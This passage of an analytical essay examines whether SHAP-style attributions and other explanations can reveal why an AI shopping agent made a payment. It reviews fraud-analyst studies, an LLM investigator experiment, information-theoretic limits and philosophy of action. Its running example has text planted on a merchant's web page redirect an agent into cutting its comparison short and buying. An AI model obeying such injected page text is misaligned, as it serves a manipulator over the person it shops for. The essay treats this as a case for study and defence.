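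On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53.0% of their fields in common, compared with 41.0% for SHAP and LIME and 23.5% for LIME and TreeInterpreter. Two random lists of six fields would share about 5%, so the methods clearly picked up some of the same things, but even the closest pair typically shared only about three of six fields. These figures count only which fields appear, so two methods could list the same field and still disagree about whether it raised or lowered the score.

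LIME was also repetitive. Across all the payments, it used only 34 of the 111 fields, and one field appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. SHAP used 89 fields and TreeInterpreter used 107. The analysts in the study rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide faster, and Jesus and colleagues suspect the repetition was why.

LIME and SHAP can disagree and still both describe the same model correctly, because they are based on different comparisons. But the analysts saw every explanation in the same format, six fields coloured red or green, which didn't show the kind of comparison behind it.

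### Do attributions improve decisions?

An explanation with these weaknesses could still help people make better decisions, for instance by drawing their attention to the right part of a record. Jesus and colleagues tested this with three professional fraud analysts and 1,300 of the retailer's payments. They took all the payments from the review band, where the model was unsure, and chose them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the risk score as well, and then 300 with each of the three kinds of explanation.

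With the data alone, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per payment. Adding the score cut the time to 44.6 seconds but also cut accuracy to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. When SHAP was added to the score, accuracy was 59.7% and the time was 45.7 seconds. SHAP seems to have restored most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and neither were the improvements with LIME and TreeInterpreter.

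A follow-up study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), came to a less favourable conclusion. It involved the same retailer and the same three analysts, and several people belonged to both research teams. The experiment kept the review band's real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Each condition had 500 payments. Two conditions were placebos. One showed randomly chosen fields as the explanation, and the other showed fields that couldn't matter, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

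They also changed the measure of success. When only 15% of payments are fraudulent, approving everything is 85% accurate, and accuracy doesn't reflect how much money is at stake. So they estimated the revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value. A blocked genuine payment counted as a loss of 0.8 times its value, half for the chance of losing the sale and the rest for the chance of losing the customer. They chose these weights from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts.

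| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random fields | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
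| Data, score and irrelevant fields | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the real explanations significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy compared with the score alone, and the placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fall in fraud caught was not statistically significant, and each condition contained only about 75 frauds.

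The analysts still felt better informed. They rated the information as high quality for 64% of payments with SHAP, against 54% with the score alone. With LIME they were sure of their decision 36% of the time, against 24%, but their decisions were no better. They could tell that the placebos were poor explanations and rated them low, but this didn't affect how well they did.

I think three analysts are too few to settle the matter. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation method, so part of the slowdown may have come from getting used to a new screen. They had little time with each method and no feedback on their mistakes. In interviews, one said that explanations could point to data worth a closer look. Another ignored them once they stopped making sense, and the third checked them carefully and expected to get faster with time. The analysts wanted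 to know how accurate earlier explanations had been, but none of the tested methods showed this.

A larger experiment with less experienced people had a similar result. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 159 participants, most of them students, to judge whether a model's positive predictions were correct. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, first without SHAP values and then with them. Accuracy rose from 59% to 61%, which was not significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. A second experiment, about school grades, also found no significant improvement.

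SHAP did change what the participants thought about. In one of the school cases, the number of absences had a large SHAP value. Of the 29 people who saw the SHAP values, 11 mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. When participants found an explanation odd, they typically adjusted how much they trusted the model's score. So attributions can direct people's attention, but in these studies that didn't reliably lead to better decisions. Fraud analysts with months of practice and regular feedback might do better, but these experiments didn't test that.

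### A language model as the reviewer

A language model could also explain the attributions to the reviewer. In *ChequeMark*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they developed at Royal Bank of Canada for cheques that businesses deposit after hours. Checking one alert can take a fraud team up to twenty minutes, partly because the information is spread over several old systems. In their design, a language model turns SHAP values and evidence about connected accounts into a plain-language explanation for a fraud officer, who makes the decision.

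Sharma went further and let a language model reach the verdict. The investigator, built on Llama 3.3 70B, received a case number and could call four tools, which supplied the transaction details, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP values, information about the accounts' other transactions, and the distances to the most similar fraudulent and genuine payments in the training data. It had to use at least two of the tools and could take up to eight rounds before answering "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and giving its reasons in writing.

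The test used 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. The investigator was right in 39 cases, or 65.0%. A rule that labeled every payment with a score of at least 0.5 as fraudulent was right in 43, or 71.7%. The investigator and the rule disagreed on eight payments, and in six of them the investigator replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, often with a coherent explanation.

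In one case, somebody withdrew 411,566.70 units of the simulated currency through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier's score was 0.677, and the two largest SHAP values both pointed towards fraud. The investigator called the score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. It then answered "not fraud" because the nearest genuine payment, at a distance of 0.014, was closer than the nearest fraudulent one, at 0.072. The payment was fraudulent. In all eight disagreements, the classifier's score was above 0.5 and the investigator cleared the payment because it resembled a genuine one.

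Sharma's written reasons helped to find this flaw because they showed which evidence the investigator had relied on, but they didn't show whether a verdict was right. The investigator also never chose "escalate", so Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the investigator disagrees with a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule flagged two of the errors and no correct verdicts, but Sharma had devised it after looking at the same 60 cases.

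The experiment included no test without SHAP, so it can't separate SHAP's effect from that of the other evidence or show that SHAP misled the investigator. In the withdrawal case, the SHAP values supported the correct decision and the investigator overruled them. The gap between 39 and 43 is also small. If each disagreement had been equally likely to help or to harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The study covers one run of one model with one set of instructions, and an investigator built differently might do better.

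The payments came from PaySim, a simulator based on aggregate patterns from a real mobile money service. Every label in this synthetic data is known to be correct, whereas a bank may never discover some of its frauds. One clear case, even a simulated one, is enough to show that a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong verdict, but the simulated data doesn't show how often this happens with real payments. The trace in the sender's balance shows how far simulated fraud can differ from real fraud, and the even split between fraudulent and genuine cases is nothing like what a bank would see.

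According to Sharma, the investigator didn't do better than the classifier because all four tools drew on the same classifier and the same transaction data. The investigator could therefore rearrange the evidence but had no independent information about what had happened.

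## Why a payment record does not reveal the agent's earlier decisions

Like the language model in Sharma's study, a reviewer who uses SHAP to find out why an AI agent made a payment gets no information from beyond the payment data. The argument has three premises:

1. A SHAP explanation depends only on the scoring model, the transaction record and the baseline.
2. Different histories of the agent can produce the same record.
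3. Those histories give different answers to the question of why the agent acted.

If all three are true, the explanation can't distinguish between such histories. In history A of the camera payment, the agent compared prices, while in history B, text on the merchant's page cut the comparison short. The issuer's model receives $480, 02:10 and a new merchant in both histories, and SHAP gives 0.29 to the amount, 0.18 to the hour and 0.28 to the merchant each time.

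Switching to a different attribution method wouldn't reveal the agent's earlier decisions either. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, differ in only three choices: how to leave a field out, which aspect of the model's behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each field's influence. A fraud team can make all three choices and calculate the result without any access to the agent.

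The payment record also reveals little about an agent's reasons because it describes only the last step of the trajectory. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent's early misreading of its surroundings might limit its reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool after four steps and cause a visible failure only after seven. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing an agent's behaviour to its causes, found that the evidence often lies far from the behaviour. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that attribution methods ranked features consistently for ordinary predictions but could not reliably diagnose what went wrong in an agent's run.

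### The limit in general form

Call the agent's history *H*, the transaction record *X* and the explanation *E*. If the issuer fixed the model and the baseline independently of this history, then

*I*(*H*; *E*) ≤ *I*(*H*; *X*)

Here *I*(*H*; *X*) is the mutual information between the history and the record. It measures, in bits, how much seeing the record reduces uncertainty about the history on average. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the probability of each possible record is the same whatever the agent did earlier, the mutual information is zero.

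The explanation can't contain more information about the history than the record does, a result known as the data processing inequality. The explanation is calculated from the record, so it adds no information about the history for someone who already knows the record. Some methods, such as Kernel SHAP, randomly sample sets of fields, but this randomness is unrelated to the agent.

The explanation can easily contain less information than the payment record. If a tree model treats all times between midnight and five the same way, two otherwise identical payments made at 02:10 and 04:30 get the same attributions, so the exact time can't be recovered from the attributions alone.

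For the camera payment, suppose the reviewer starts with a 10% probability that the agent's history was type B. If the record is equally likely under A and B, the probability stays at 10%. Now suppose the record is three times as likely under B as under A, perhaps because pages with planted text mostly belong to shops that the cardholder has never used. The odds of B to A then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

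The reviewer then opens the SHAP explanation. The three attributions for this record would be the same under history A or B, so they multiply the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 25%. A large attribution for the new merchant doesn't make history B more likely, because the reviewer has already taken the new merchant into account.

### What the limit means for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a version of this result for decisions. The proof assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of evidence occurs with each state of the world, and who always takes the action with the best expected result. If this decision-maker already has the model's inputs and its prediction, an explanation calculated from them does not improve the expected quality of the decision.

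To put the result in dollars, suppose that approving a payment with history B costs $480 and blocking one with history A costs $100 in lost business. As before, 10% of payments have history B. Large night-time payments to new merchants make up 30% of payments with history B and 10% of those with history A, so such a record is again three times as likely under B.

| What the reviewer sees | Share of payments | Probability of B | Better action | Expected cost |
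|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 100% | 10% | Approve | $48.00 |
| A large night-time payment to a new merchant | 12% | 25% | Block | $75.00 |
| Any other record | 88% | 8% | Approve | $38.18 |

With the record, the average cost is $42.60 per payment, which is $5.40 less than without it. If the reviewer also gets the attributions, the average cost is still $42.60. A reviewer who got the attributions but not the record could save at most $5.40. The reviewer starts with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the history. The record removes 0.019 bits on average, or about 4%, and the attributions can't remove more than that.

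Guo and colleagues also showed that an ideal decision-maker who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the prediction itself. Real reviewers often do gain from a risk score, because they haven't seen millions of payments and the score condenses what the model learned from them. An attribution may also teach them something, for instance that the model treats night-time purchases at new merchants as much riskier than either fact alone would suggest. But this is knowledge about the model and the payments it learned from, and it would be the same if this agent had behaved differently.

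### Noticing what is already in the record

A calculation can still make information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text holds as much information as the plain text for someone with unlimited computing power, but a person can read only the plain text. To capture this difference, the paper defines a measure of information that depends on which prediction methods the observer can use. By this measure, decryption creates usable information, and the data processing inequality no longer holds.

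A reviewer with only a minute to read a record with hundreds of fields may overlook the one showing that the delivery address changed an hour before the purchase. A large attribution could draw attention to that field, which may help the reviewer learn about the agent from the record. But an attribution can't reveal information that the record doesn't contain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that if data are statistically independent of what an observer wants to predict, they contain no usable information about it. If the whole record is equally likely under two possible earlier decisions, highlighting part of it can't help a reviewer tell which one the agent made.

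Whether explanations help people depends on the task. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so much of the gain may not have come from the words LIME selected. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than 2 points. Guo and colleagues found that these explanations contained little information that people weren't already using. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that SHAP did not measurably improve the decisions of professional fraud analysts.

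An attribution contains no more information about the agent than the payment record does, though it may help a person notice what the record contains. If the record reveals something about the agent's history, a SHAP explanation may reveal some of it too.

### When the explanation depends on more than the record

The first premise can fail if the model or the baseline changes because of what happened to the agent. Suppose several customers complain that their shopping assistants bought things they didn't want from this merchant. The issuer labels those payments fraudulent, retrains its model and recomputes the attributions for the camera payment. The new-merchant field might have a larger attribution than before, and the increase would be evidence for history B. But that evidence comes from the complaints, and the reviewer would learn more by reading them.

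Another exception is a variant of SHAP, included in Covert and colleagues' framework, that divides up the model's error on a payment instead of its score. Calculating the error requires the payment's true label, which can contain information about the agent. In the camera case it probably wouldn't, because a phone call to the cardholder would lead to the label "genuine" under either history. If the investigator had found the planted text and labelled the payment "fraudulent", the explanation of the error would differ between A and B, but the investigator would already know which history was true.

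The third premise depends on how detailed an answer the reviewer wants. In both histories, the agent bought a camera because the woman told it to, and a reviewer who only wants to know whether she ordered one needs no more detail than that. Someone deciding who should bear the loss needs to know why the agent chose this shop. The merchant in history B may also have had the best offer anyway. The agent might then have bought the same camera without the planted text, and the difference between the histories would matter less than it first seemed. The reviewer can't determine this from the transaction record either, because it contains neither the other shops' prices nor the planted text.

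### Adding fields about the agent

The second premise is easier to challenge, since an issuer can add fields until different histories no longer look alike. Ogunsusi tested this in a simulation that started from 1,296,675 synthetic card transactions, 7,506 of them fraudulent. Ogunsusi linked the customers to 1,422 simulated agents with identities, trust scores, spending limits and permitted scopes. The simulation included 12,317 attack transactions of five kinds.

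Ogunsusi trained the same type of tree-based model on three sets of fields, ten times each, and compared the average F1 scores. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. The average was 0.521 with basic transaction fields, 0.675 after adding fields about the customer's past behaviour, and 0.695 after also adding fields about the agent. Both improvements were statistically significant. The agent fields seem to have helped much less, but Ogunsusi always added them last. They might have contributed more if they had come first, just as a player's contribution in the Shapley calculation can depend on when the player joins.

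The full system combined the fraud score with explicit rules about the agent's identity, spending limit and scope.

| Simulated attack | Detected | What the system did with the payments |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its permitted scope | 100% | Rejected all |
| Someone misuses delegated spending authority | 100% | Rejected all |
| An agent departs sharply from its usual behaviour | 99.77% | Sent 97.79% to review |
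| An attacker poses as a trusted agent | 99.73% | Sent 83.46% to review and rejected 16.15% |
| Someone manipulates or takes over a legitimate agent | 72.27% | Sent 72.52% to review and approved 27.29% |

These fields can carry information about an agent's history. Suppose an agent has a 10% prior probability of being compromised, and the system reviews or rejects 1.03% of ordinary payments, which was its rate for legitimate transactions in the simulation. If the system reviews or rejects a payment, the probability that the agent is compromised rises to about 89%. If it approves the payment, the probability falls to about 3%. So the second premise doesn't hold for every pair of histories, and how often it holds depends on what the record contains.

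Ogunsusi simulated the attacks, though, so the detection rates partly measure how well the system recovered patterns built into the simulation. The perfect result for scope violations is also less impressive because, when a record states what an agent may do, a simple rule can reject anything else without a statistical model. History B is most like the last row of the table. A signed mandate in the record wouldn't distinguish it from history A, since the mandate would state the same $500 limit in both.

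Even when the system detects an attack, a reviewer learns only that the agent is probably compromised, not whether a thief has its credentials or a web page misled it. SHAP doesn't show which happened, because in Ogunsusi's system it explains only the fraud score, which is separate from the rules. If the system rejects a payment for being outside the agent's scope, the SHAP values might highlight the amount and the hour, although neither was the reason for the rejection. They also wouldn't explain why the agent went outside its scope.

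A more recent test, *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), suggests that large gaps remain. It covers twenty classes of fraud against agents that spend money, and detection was no better than chance for eight of them. Some attacks, such as a mismatch between what the principal intended and what the agent did, are visible only when a system combines two levels of data. The benchmark doesn't cover dishonest principals, but the paper predicts that they will become a major problem. A woman who did ask for a camera could later claim that her agent had acted without permission. According to the paper, nobody can disprove such a claim today because "nothing records what was delegated".

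### Adding the account's history

An issuer can also give the model more of the account's history. Some fraud models take a whole sequence of events as input, so attributions for the latest payment alone would leave out most of what they use. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts SHAP to such models.

They tested it on a bank's model for detecting account takeover, in which a thief gets into a customer's account and makes payments from it. The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% were logins, 20% were transactions, and 10% were "enrollments", such as changing a password or logging in from a new device. The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads the events in order and keeps a running summary of them. On the test data, it caught 79.9% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89% of the legitimate cases.

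TimeSHAP can treat each event as a player in the Shapley calculation. To leave an event out, it replaces all the event's fields with their average values in the training data and runs the model on the altered sequence. It can do the same for one field across all events, or for one field of one event.

Long sequences make event attributions difficult to compute. The median sequence had about 139 events, and the number of possible sets of events doubles with each one added. TimeSHAP therefore works backwards from the latest event until the combined attribution of everything older is close to zero, then treats those older events as one player. With the tolerance that Bento and colleagues chose, this reduced the median number of players to 14. Over ten runs, it also reduced the standard deviation of the attributions from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean. That is still a lot of variation, so a reviewer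 shouldn't read much into small differences from a single run.

In the sequences the model flagged, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and earlier events accounted for the rest. In one sequence of 286 events, the latest payment contributed very little to the score.

| Event | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Change to the account's settings, four events earlier | 0.48 |
| Login, three events earlier | 0.049 |
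| Transaction, two events earlier | 0.089 |
| Transaction, one event earlier | 0.24 |
| The latest transaction, which the model scored 0.84 | 0.001 |

Fraud analysts recognise the pattern of a settings change, a login and then a payment, because thieves often follow it after getting into an account. An explanation of the latest payment alone would not have shown this pattern. The longer record included some of the thief's earlier steps because those steps took place at the bank. This is an exception to the claim that payment data can't reveal upstream events.

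TimeSHAP still explains the scoring model. It changes the model's inputs and observes how the score changes, but it doesn't test whether the latest payment would have happened without the settings change. The transaction just before the latest one has an attribution of 0.24, but that doesn't mean it caused the latest payment. If a thief had taken over the account, the thief probably made both. The attributions don't establish a connection between the settings change and the later payments. Analysts can make that connection because they know how account takeovers work.

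A shopping agent's searches and comparisons, by contrast, don't appear among the bank's events. The woman's account could have the same logins, earlier purchases and settings in histories A and B, in which case TimeSHAP would give the same attributions for both.

An issuer might learn more from many cardholders' records, which it could collect without seeing inside any agent. Suppose the merchant's page steers either every shopping agent that visits or none, with a 10% prior probability that it steers them. Suppose also that each payment's record is 1.5 times as likely if the page steers agents as if it doesn't, and that the payments are otherwise independent. One such record raises the probability of steering to about 14%, and ten raise it to 86.5%. But if each record is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10% however many records the issuer collects.

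## What it means to explain an action

More data about an agent will help a reviewer only if the reviewer can use it to answer their question, and "Why did the agent buy this camera here?" can mean at least five things. The table shows how someone who knew everything that happened in each history would answer each version of the question.

| Question | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the purchase? | The woman's instruction, the search results, the merchant's page and the model's training | The same, including the planted text on the page |
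| For what reason did the agent buy here? | This merchant had the best offer | The page said to stop comparing and buy |
| What goal did the purchase serve? | Getting the woman a camera for under $500 | The same, and possibly doing what the page said |
| Why this shop rather than another? | The others had worse offers | The agent stopped before it had compared them |
| Did the agent have permission? | Yes, it followed her instruction | It kept to her price limit, but she never agreed to let a merchant direct her agent |

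The goal is nearly the same in both histories, so it explains why the agent bought a camera but not why it chose this shop. The causes of the purchase include the model's training and the search engine's ranking, neither of which the agent need have taken into account. Reasons are a narrower category, because a reason must be something that, from the agent's point of view, counted in favour of buying from this shop.

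Having a good reason for a payment is different from having permission to make it. An agent that spends $510 on a much better camera may have a good reason but no permission. In history B, the agent had permission to spend $480 but chose this shop for a bad reason. Proving what a principal permitted requires a record such as a mandate, not an account of the agent's reasoning.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' questions into cause ("Why did I get this result?"), process ("How did the agent arrive at it?") and impact ("What does it mean for me?"). The cause question could refer to any of the top four rows of the table, and none of the three is directly about permission.

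### Reasons and causes

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. These are all descriptions of one action, and each answers "Why?" about the one before it. If he could truthfully say "I didn't know I was doing that" when asked about one of these descriptions, the action would not be intentional under that description.

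The same test applies to the camera purchase, if we are willing to talk about an agent this way. The agent submits a form to pay the merchant, and pays the merchant to get the camera. In history B, it also rewards someone for manipulating it. If the agent did not recognise the text as manipulation, it bought the camera intentionally but did not intentionally reward the manipulator.

Anscombe did not think that giving a reason meant naming a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" did the most to change that view. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson took a reason to consist of a pro-attitude, such as wanting a cheap camera, and a related belief, such as believing that buying here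 would get one. Davidson held that this pair also causes the action.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises his argument that a person can have many reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, the one that causes the action. Suppose the agent in history B had already noticed that this merchant was cheap. It then had a good reason to buy here, but if the planted text led it to buy, the low price was not the reason it acted on. The operative reason is the consideration that in fact made a difference. The stated reason is the one the agent gives in its reasoning text or in a later answer, and it may be different.

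A simple way to check whether something made a difference is to ask what would have happened without it, but this can fail when there is a backup. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet her throw was the cause. Their definition of causation counts it as one because the bottle would not have shattered if she hadn't thrown and Billy had still not thrown. The camera purchase has the same structure if the merchant in history B really did have the best offer, because without the planted text the agent would have finished comparing and bought the same camera. If we hold fixed that the agent never finished comparing, it would not have bought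 the camera without the text, so the text was a cause.

Davidson also saw that a want and a belief can cause someone to do something without being their reason for doing it. In his example, a climber wants to save himself and realises that he could do so by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. A shopping agent could have a similar accident if it opened the checkout page to look up the delivery cost and pressed the button that placed the order.

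Philosophers still disagree about what reasons are. Hans-Johann Glock contrasts Davidson's view, that reasons are states of believing and desiring, with the view that reasons are what someone believes or desires. On the second view, the agent's reason in history A is the merchant's price, not a belief about the price. A reviewer can check a price on a stored page more easily than a belief.

In *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), a study of everyday explanations of behaviour, the psychologist Bertram Malle distinguished reasons from the causal history of reasons. People who give reasons mention beliefs, desires and valuings, which are likes or dislikes of an action or its outcome. The causal history covers background factors, such as upbringing or personality, that led someone to have those reasons. An agent's training belongs to the causal history. The planted text was a reason if the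 agent treated it as an instruction ("the page said so"), and part of the causal history if it only made the agent more likely to stop searching, without counting in favour of buying.

### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews social science research and concludes that people ask for contrastive explanations. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. *Explainable AI* (2017) uses "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the expected alternative.

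The camera purchase has several possible foils. The woman might have expected the agent to use a shop she knew, to wait until morning, to ask her before paying, or to buy nothing. In history A, the price explains why the agent didn't choose another shop, but not why it didn't ask her first. It might not have asked because she never told it to.

A good answer cites something that differs between the fact and the foil, a rule the philosopher Peter Lipton called the Difference Condition. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) illustrates it with telling a magpie from a similar bird. Both birds have a beak and feathers, so citing those doesn't help, but the magpie's white colouring distinguishes it. Similarly, "the camera cost less than $500" does not explain why the agent chose this shop if other shops also had cameras under $500. The answer has to cover only the difference, so a person can give it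 without knowing all the causes of the purchase.

People often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different outcome, such as this merchant charging $20 more. A contrastive explanation says what separates two outcomes, such as one offer being cheaper than the other. The distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes. SHAP values also involve a comparison, but it is with baseline payments rather than with other actions the agent could have taken.

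According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and argues that traditional theories can handle the ones that are. Even if he is right, a reviewer can still benefit from asking the woman what she expected the agent to do.

### Agents that store their reasons

Some of these questions are easy to answer for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents because their designers program them with explicit goals and conditions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as what the agent takes to be true and desires as the states of the world it aims to reach. To pursue an intention, the agent typically selects a plan and carries it out.

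*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to generate an explanation from the agent's stored tree of goals and plans. In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen if it has its own staff card or a colleague's, use a machine in Ann's office if Ann is there, or buy good coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen, and someone asks why it fetched the card.

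The algorithm first searches up the tree for the goals the action served. It then collects the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. Finally, for each option that was available but not chosen, it adds a preference for the chosen one. This gives six factors. If the person asks why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the algorithm keeps only two of the six.

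| Factor | Type | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted coffee from the kitchen | Desire | No |
| Its own card was available | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The agent could have got into the kitchen with either card, so the factors that explain why it wanted kitchen coffee don't explain its choice of card. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the contrastive answers stayed about the same length on average once the full answers had more than ten factors.

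These explanations come from the same goals and conditions that the agent uses to select its actions, so there is good reason to think they give the reasons it acted on. The case is weaker for the preferences, because in this version the algorithm infers them from the choice itself. Saying that the agent preferred its own card may therefore add little to saying that it chose that card.

Researchers have also tested which of these explanations people like. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) had 20 trainees judge the usefulness of explanations from four algorithms. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) uses an example closer to the camera purchase, in which a phone assistant buys its user a bus ticket without asking. The full explanation is that no bicycle was available but money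 was, that the bus was quickest and the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user, and that the assistant wanted the user to be able to take the bus, which required a ticket.

Participants ranked five versions of this explanation. Their favorite combined beliefs with the valuing about speed and left out the rest. Including a valuing made the odds that people would prefer an explanation about 11 times as high, compared with 2.3 times for beliefs and 1.7 times for desires. An explanation was less popular when it included the step about needing a ticket, but only the longest version did, so its length may have been the reason.

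In Winikoff's later study, each participant received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none for the actions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed responses from 104 people, after excluding 57 others who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none.

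When asked directly, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that some contrastive explanations compared the action with an alternative the participants hadn't thought of. In one, the robot explained why it turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn.

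### A formal test for intention

A language-model agent has no goal tree of this kind for a reviewer to consult, so the reviewer needs another way to tell which outcomes the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Their definition requires a causal model of the situation, probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that assigns a number to each possible result.

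An agent intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O*′, containing *O*, such that

*EU*(*a*) ≤ max *EU*(*a*′, with *O*′ as it would be under *a*)

and no smaller part of *O*′ also meets this condition. *EU* is expected utility, and the maximum runs over a chosen reference set of alternatives *a*′. The left side is the value of what the agent did. The right side is the value of the best alternative if the outcomes in *O*′ were going to turn out the same anyway. If the alternative is then at least as good, those outcomes were the point of the action.

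The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent may need several reasons to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would not donate for only one of these benefits. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but the rule about smaller sets excludes the newsletter from her intentions because the other outcomes are enough to make her donate.

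In history A, suppose the agent's utility function assigns the camera a value of $600 to the woman. The agent expects that buying from a new merchant at night will lead to a phone call from the issuer, which will take $10 worth of her time. Buying here is therefore worth $600 − $480 − $10 = $110. A familiar shop charges $495 for the same camera and would not trigger a call, so buying there is worth $105, and buying nothing is worth $0. The agent therefore picks the best option, which is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition for intending the action itself.

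The next step is to compare buying here with buying nothing, and guarantee one outcome at a time.

| What happens even if the agent buys nothing | Value of buying nothing | As good as $110? | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman gets the camera | $600 | Yes | Yes, as the goal |
| The merchant receives $480 for her order and sends the camera | $110 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The woman gets a call from the issuer | −$10 | No | No |

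In the second row, the payment also leads to the call, so the value is again 600 − 480 − 10. The call in the third row is a side effect that the agent foresaw but did not intend. Ward and colleagues give another example, in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. This matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes almost certain side effects, so it would include the destruction of the car and possibly the phone call.

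The result changes if the reference set contains the familiar shop instead of the option of buying nothing. Guaranteeing the camera then makes no difference, because the agent would get one there anyway, so the alternative is still worth only $105. But if the familiar shop also charged $480, buying there would be worth $120. So relative to that shop, the agent intended to pay the lower price and took the camera for granted. The reference set plays the same role as the foil in a contrastive question.

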